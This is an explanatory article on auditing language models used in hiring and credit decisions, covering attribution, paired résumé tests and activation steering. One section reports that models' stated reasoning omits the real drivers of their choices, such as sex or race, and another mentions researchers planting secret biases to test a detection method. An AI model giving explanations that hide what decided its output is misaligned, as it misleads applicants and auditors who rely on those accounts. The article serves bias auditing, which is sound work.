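Grouping attributions by line makes the club look like an advantage, because the credit for "Captain" outweighs the penalty for "women's". Grouping them by factor shows the full penalty. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* averages token attributions within sentences instead of adding them. In the example, averaging would reduce the club line's attribution to 0.125 because the line has four words. Sums are safer for an audit because, with averages, the lines would no longer add up to the score gap.

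Some phrases belong to more than one factor. A college's name is part of a person's education, but it can also signal race. The auditor can count it as education in the main table and test it separately by substituting a comparable college.

### Paired résumés

A more direct way to test for discrimination is to submit two résumés that differ only in a sign of race, sex or another trait. *Bias in Bios* (2019) describes an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés under different names. Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models.

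Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that the result can depend on the rest of the prompt. With a simple prompt that warned against bias, the models treated the pairs almost equally. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. An auditor should therefore use the employer's actual prompt and job description.

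*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and found that racial bias changed direction between generations of models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. They also agreed more with one another, which raised the rate at which applicants were shut out across the models from 5.6% to 17.3%, a harm that an audit of one employer's tool can't detect.

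Karvonen and Marks also tested colleges. They added membership of an alumni network to anonymised résumés, using Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. College names carry other information, such as prestige, so the researchers needed evidence that race was responsible. They found the direction in the model's internal activations that best separated Black from white people in a different set of texts, and moved each activation to a neutral point along it:

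v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. This greatly reduced the college effect, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college name, although other traits could lie partly along the same direction.

A paired test also needs a measure of how much scores vary when the CV stays the same. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, scored 572 CVs for 11 jobs with four models, then added one line to each CV stating a sex, ethnicity or region of origin, or a name that implied one. They also scored the unchanged CVs seven times.

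| Model | Usual top five who dropped out in a repeat run | Original top five who dropped out after a line was added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |
| JEV | 2.9% | 0% to 8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |

For the two GPT models, adding the line made little more difference than running the model again, and sometimes less. The comparison isn't exact, because the repeat runs rescored every candidate, while the test of the added line rescored one at a time. But an auditor who ran each pair only once could easily mistake noise for discrimination, or miss real discrimination because of the noise.

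JEV and Laya return probabilities directly instead of writing text, and their scores hardly vary between runs. JEV's highest dropout rate was 8.2%, for both male names and white names, the reference groups. Laya moved nearly all candidates down one or two places whichever line the researchers added. Adding any name can therefore affect the ranking, so the auditor should compare two versions with different names, not one version with the original. In that comparison, JEV's largest gap between groups was only 0.37 points out of 100. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, similarly found that models used to retrieve résumés could be as sensitive to non-demographic edits as to demographic ones.

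Most paired tests cover only traits that someone thought to include. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for other traits in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). A language model read 30 sample applications and suggested factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, a language model wrote two versions of every application tested, one with more of the factor and one with less, and the model being audited decided on both. The researchers then compared how often the decision changed in each direction. If 60 of 1,336 résumés succeeded only in the version that mentioned Spanish and 20 succeeded only in the version that didn't, the effect would be (60 − 20)/1,336, or about 3 percentage points.

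The researchers found effects of about 3 to 5 points in hiring, mostly for sex and race. One model also showed an effect for Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. In loan decisions, some models favoured applications written in a formal tone. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model, the method detected 85% of them. It can't find a factor that the language model never generates as a candidate.

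### Models' own accounts of their decisions

An auditor can't rely on a chatbot's own explanation of its decision, though asking for one takes much less work than testing the model. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

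Matton and colleagues offer a more general way to measure whether a model's explanations are faithful. They divide a question into concepts, such as the candidates' ages, then change each concept and measure how far the model's answers shift. They also count how often its explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two measurements. On 30 questions about social bias, it was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with wide uncertainty.

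These averages combine different kinds of failure. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. Their wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 0.03 for each of the other concepts, but none of its explanations cited wealth. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose when the question mentioned wealth, and often chose the man asking for help when wealth wasn't mentioned. Safety training was probably the hidden factor, which is less worrying in a hiring tool than a hidden preference for women.

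Auditors can't rely on a model's step-by-step reasoning to reveal what influenced its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and its reasoning never acknowledged either. Arcuschin and colleagues found that disclosure varied between other models, with Grok 4.1 Fast mentioning one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses and GPT-4.1 mentioning it in 6%.

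A model can mention a factor without reporting its effect. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes wrote that a demographic detail was irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, and they don't test the effect of factors that a model often mentions. This makes sense for finding hidden factors, but an auditor looking for discrimination should test those factors too, because a trait may affect a model's decision even if the model writes that it is irrelevant.

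All these models are now several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The tests are easy to repeat.

### Language models as explainers of credit scores

Some developers use a language model to turn a credit model's attributions into prose. The language model's only task is to report the numbers it receives, since the credit model makes the decision. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* tested this with a small language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which received the four inputs with the largest combined SHAP and LIME attributions.

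In one case, a person earning $92,000 a year asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the credit model gave a 94% probability of default. The loan amount had by far the largest attribution, at +0.33, but the explanation omitted it and listed the applicant's age, income and venture plans as reasons for the high risk, though all three had lowered the predicted risk. An error rate can't be estimated from a single case, but the same settings would produce the same wrong explanation every time.

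*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports how accurately several language models described SHAP values. The two small models stated the direction of an input's effect correctly only 71% to 76% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate on direction and rank, and GPT-4.1 was the most accurate on the values. Some errors followed a pattern. When all three leading inputs favoured a student, two of the models described some of them as risks, perhaps because explanations of risk scores usually mention risks.

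A lender can catch many of these errors automatically. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* recommends checking that every input named in the text was in the list supplied, that each stated direction of effect matches the sign of the input's attribution, and that the text mentions the input with the largest attribution. If a check fails, the lender can use a fixed template instead. For an adverse action notice, a template is the better choice from the start, since the reasons are short and a fluent paragraph adds little. The automatic checks can't detect a badly chosen baseline, because they treat the attributions as correct.

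### What attribution adds

Paired tests measure whether a trait changes the score or decision, which is usually what auditors need to know when checking for discrimination. Attribution can help them explain the result and choose what to test next.

In the example, replacing "Maria" with "Mark" leaves the score at 2, because "women's" still triggers the penalty. An auditor who changed only names would conclude that sex doesn't affect the score. Integrated Gradients or Shapley values assign −0.5 to each word, so the auditor can see that both should be changed together. Doing so raises the score to 3, and the applicant gets an interview. The same problem could make published name tests underestimate bias when the résumés contain other signs of the trait being tested.

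In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) used a form of attribution to explain a gap between paired applications. Eleven language models wrote cover letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine models scored them from 1 to 10. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the evaluators' average for the same candidate, while letters by Llama-3.1-8B, which applicants can run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. In the worst pairing of writing models, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates still lost their place to weaker ones.

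The researchers then measured features of each letter and used regression to find which ones accounted for the differences in scores. Readability and similarity to the job advertisement explained much of the pattern. This finding, which the paired comparison alone could not have shown, gives the employer something specific to change. It is a correlation, so a good next step would be to change only the letters' readability and score them again. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses data from a European freelance marketplace and proposes a broader framework for finding which parts of a candidate's profile a model emphasises and whether this differs between groups.

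An auditor can't tell from the size of an attribution whether bias changed the decision about an applicant. Suppose another woman has Maria's résumé plus two more points of experience. She scores 4, and the signs of her sex get the same total attribution of −1. Changing them would raise her score to 5, but she gets an interview either way, whereas Maria loses hers because of those signs. Ranking applicants by the attribution to "Maria" and "women's" would rank the two women equally. To find the affected decisions, the auditor has to change all the signs of sex on each résumé, run the model several times and compare the outcomes.
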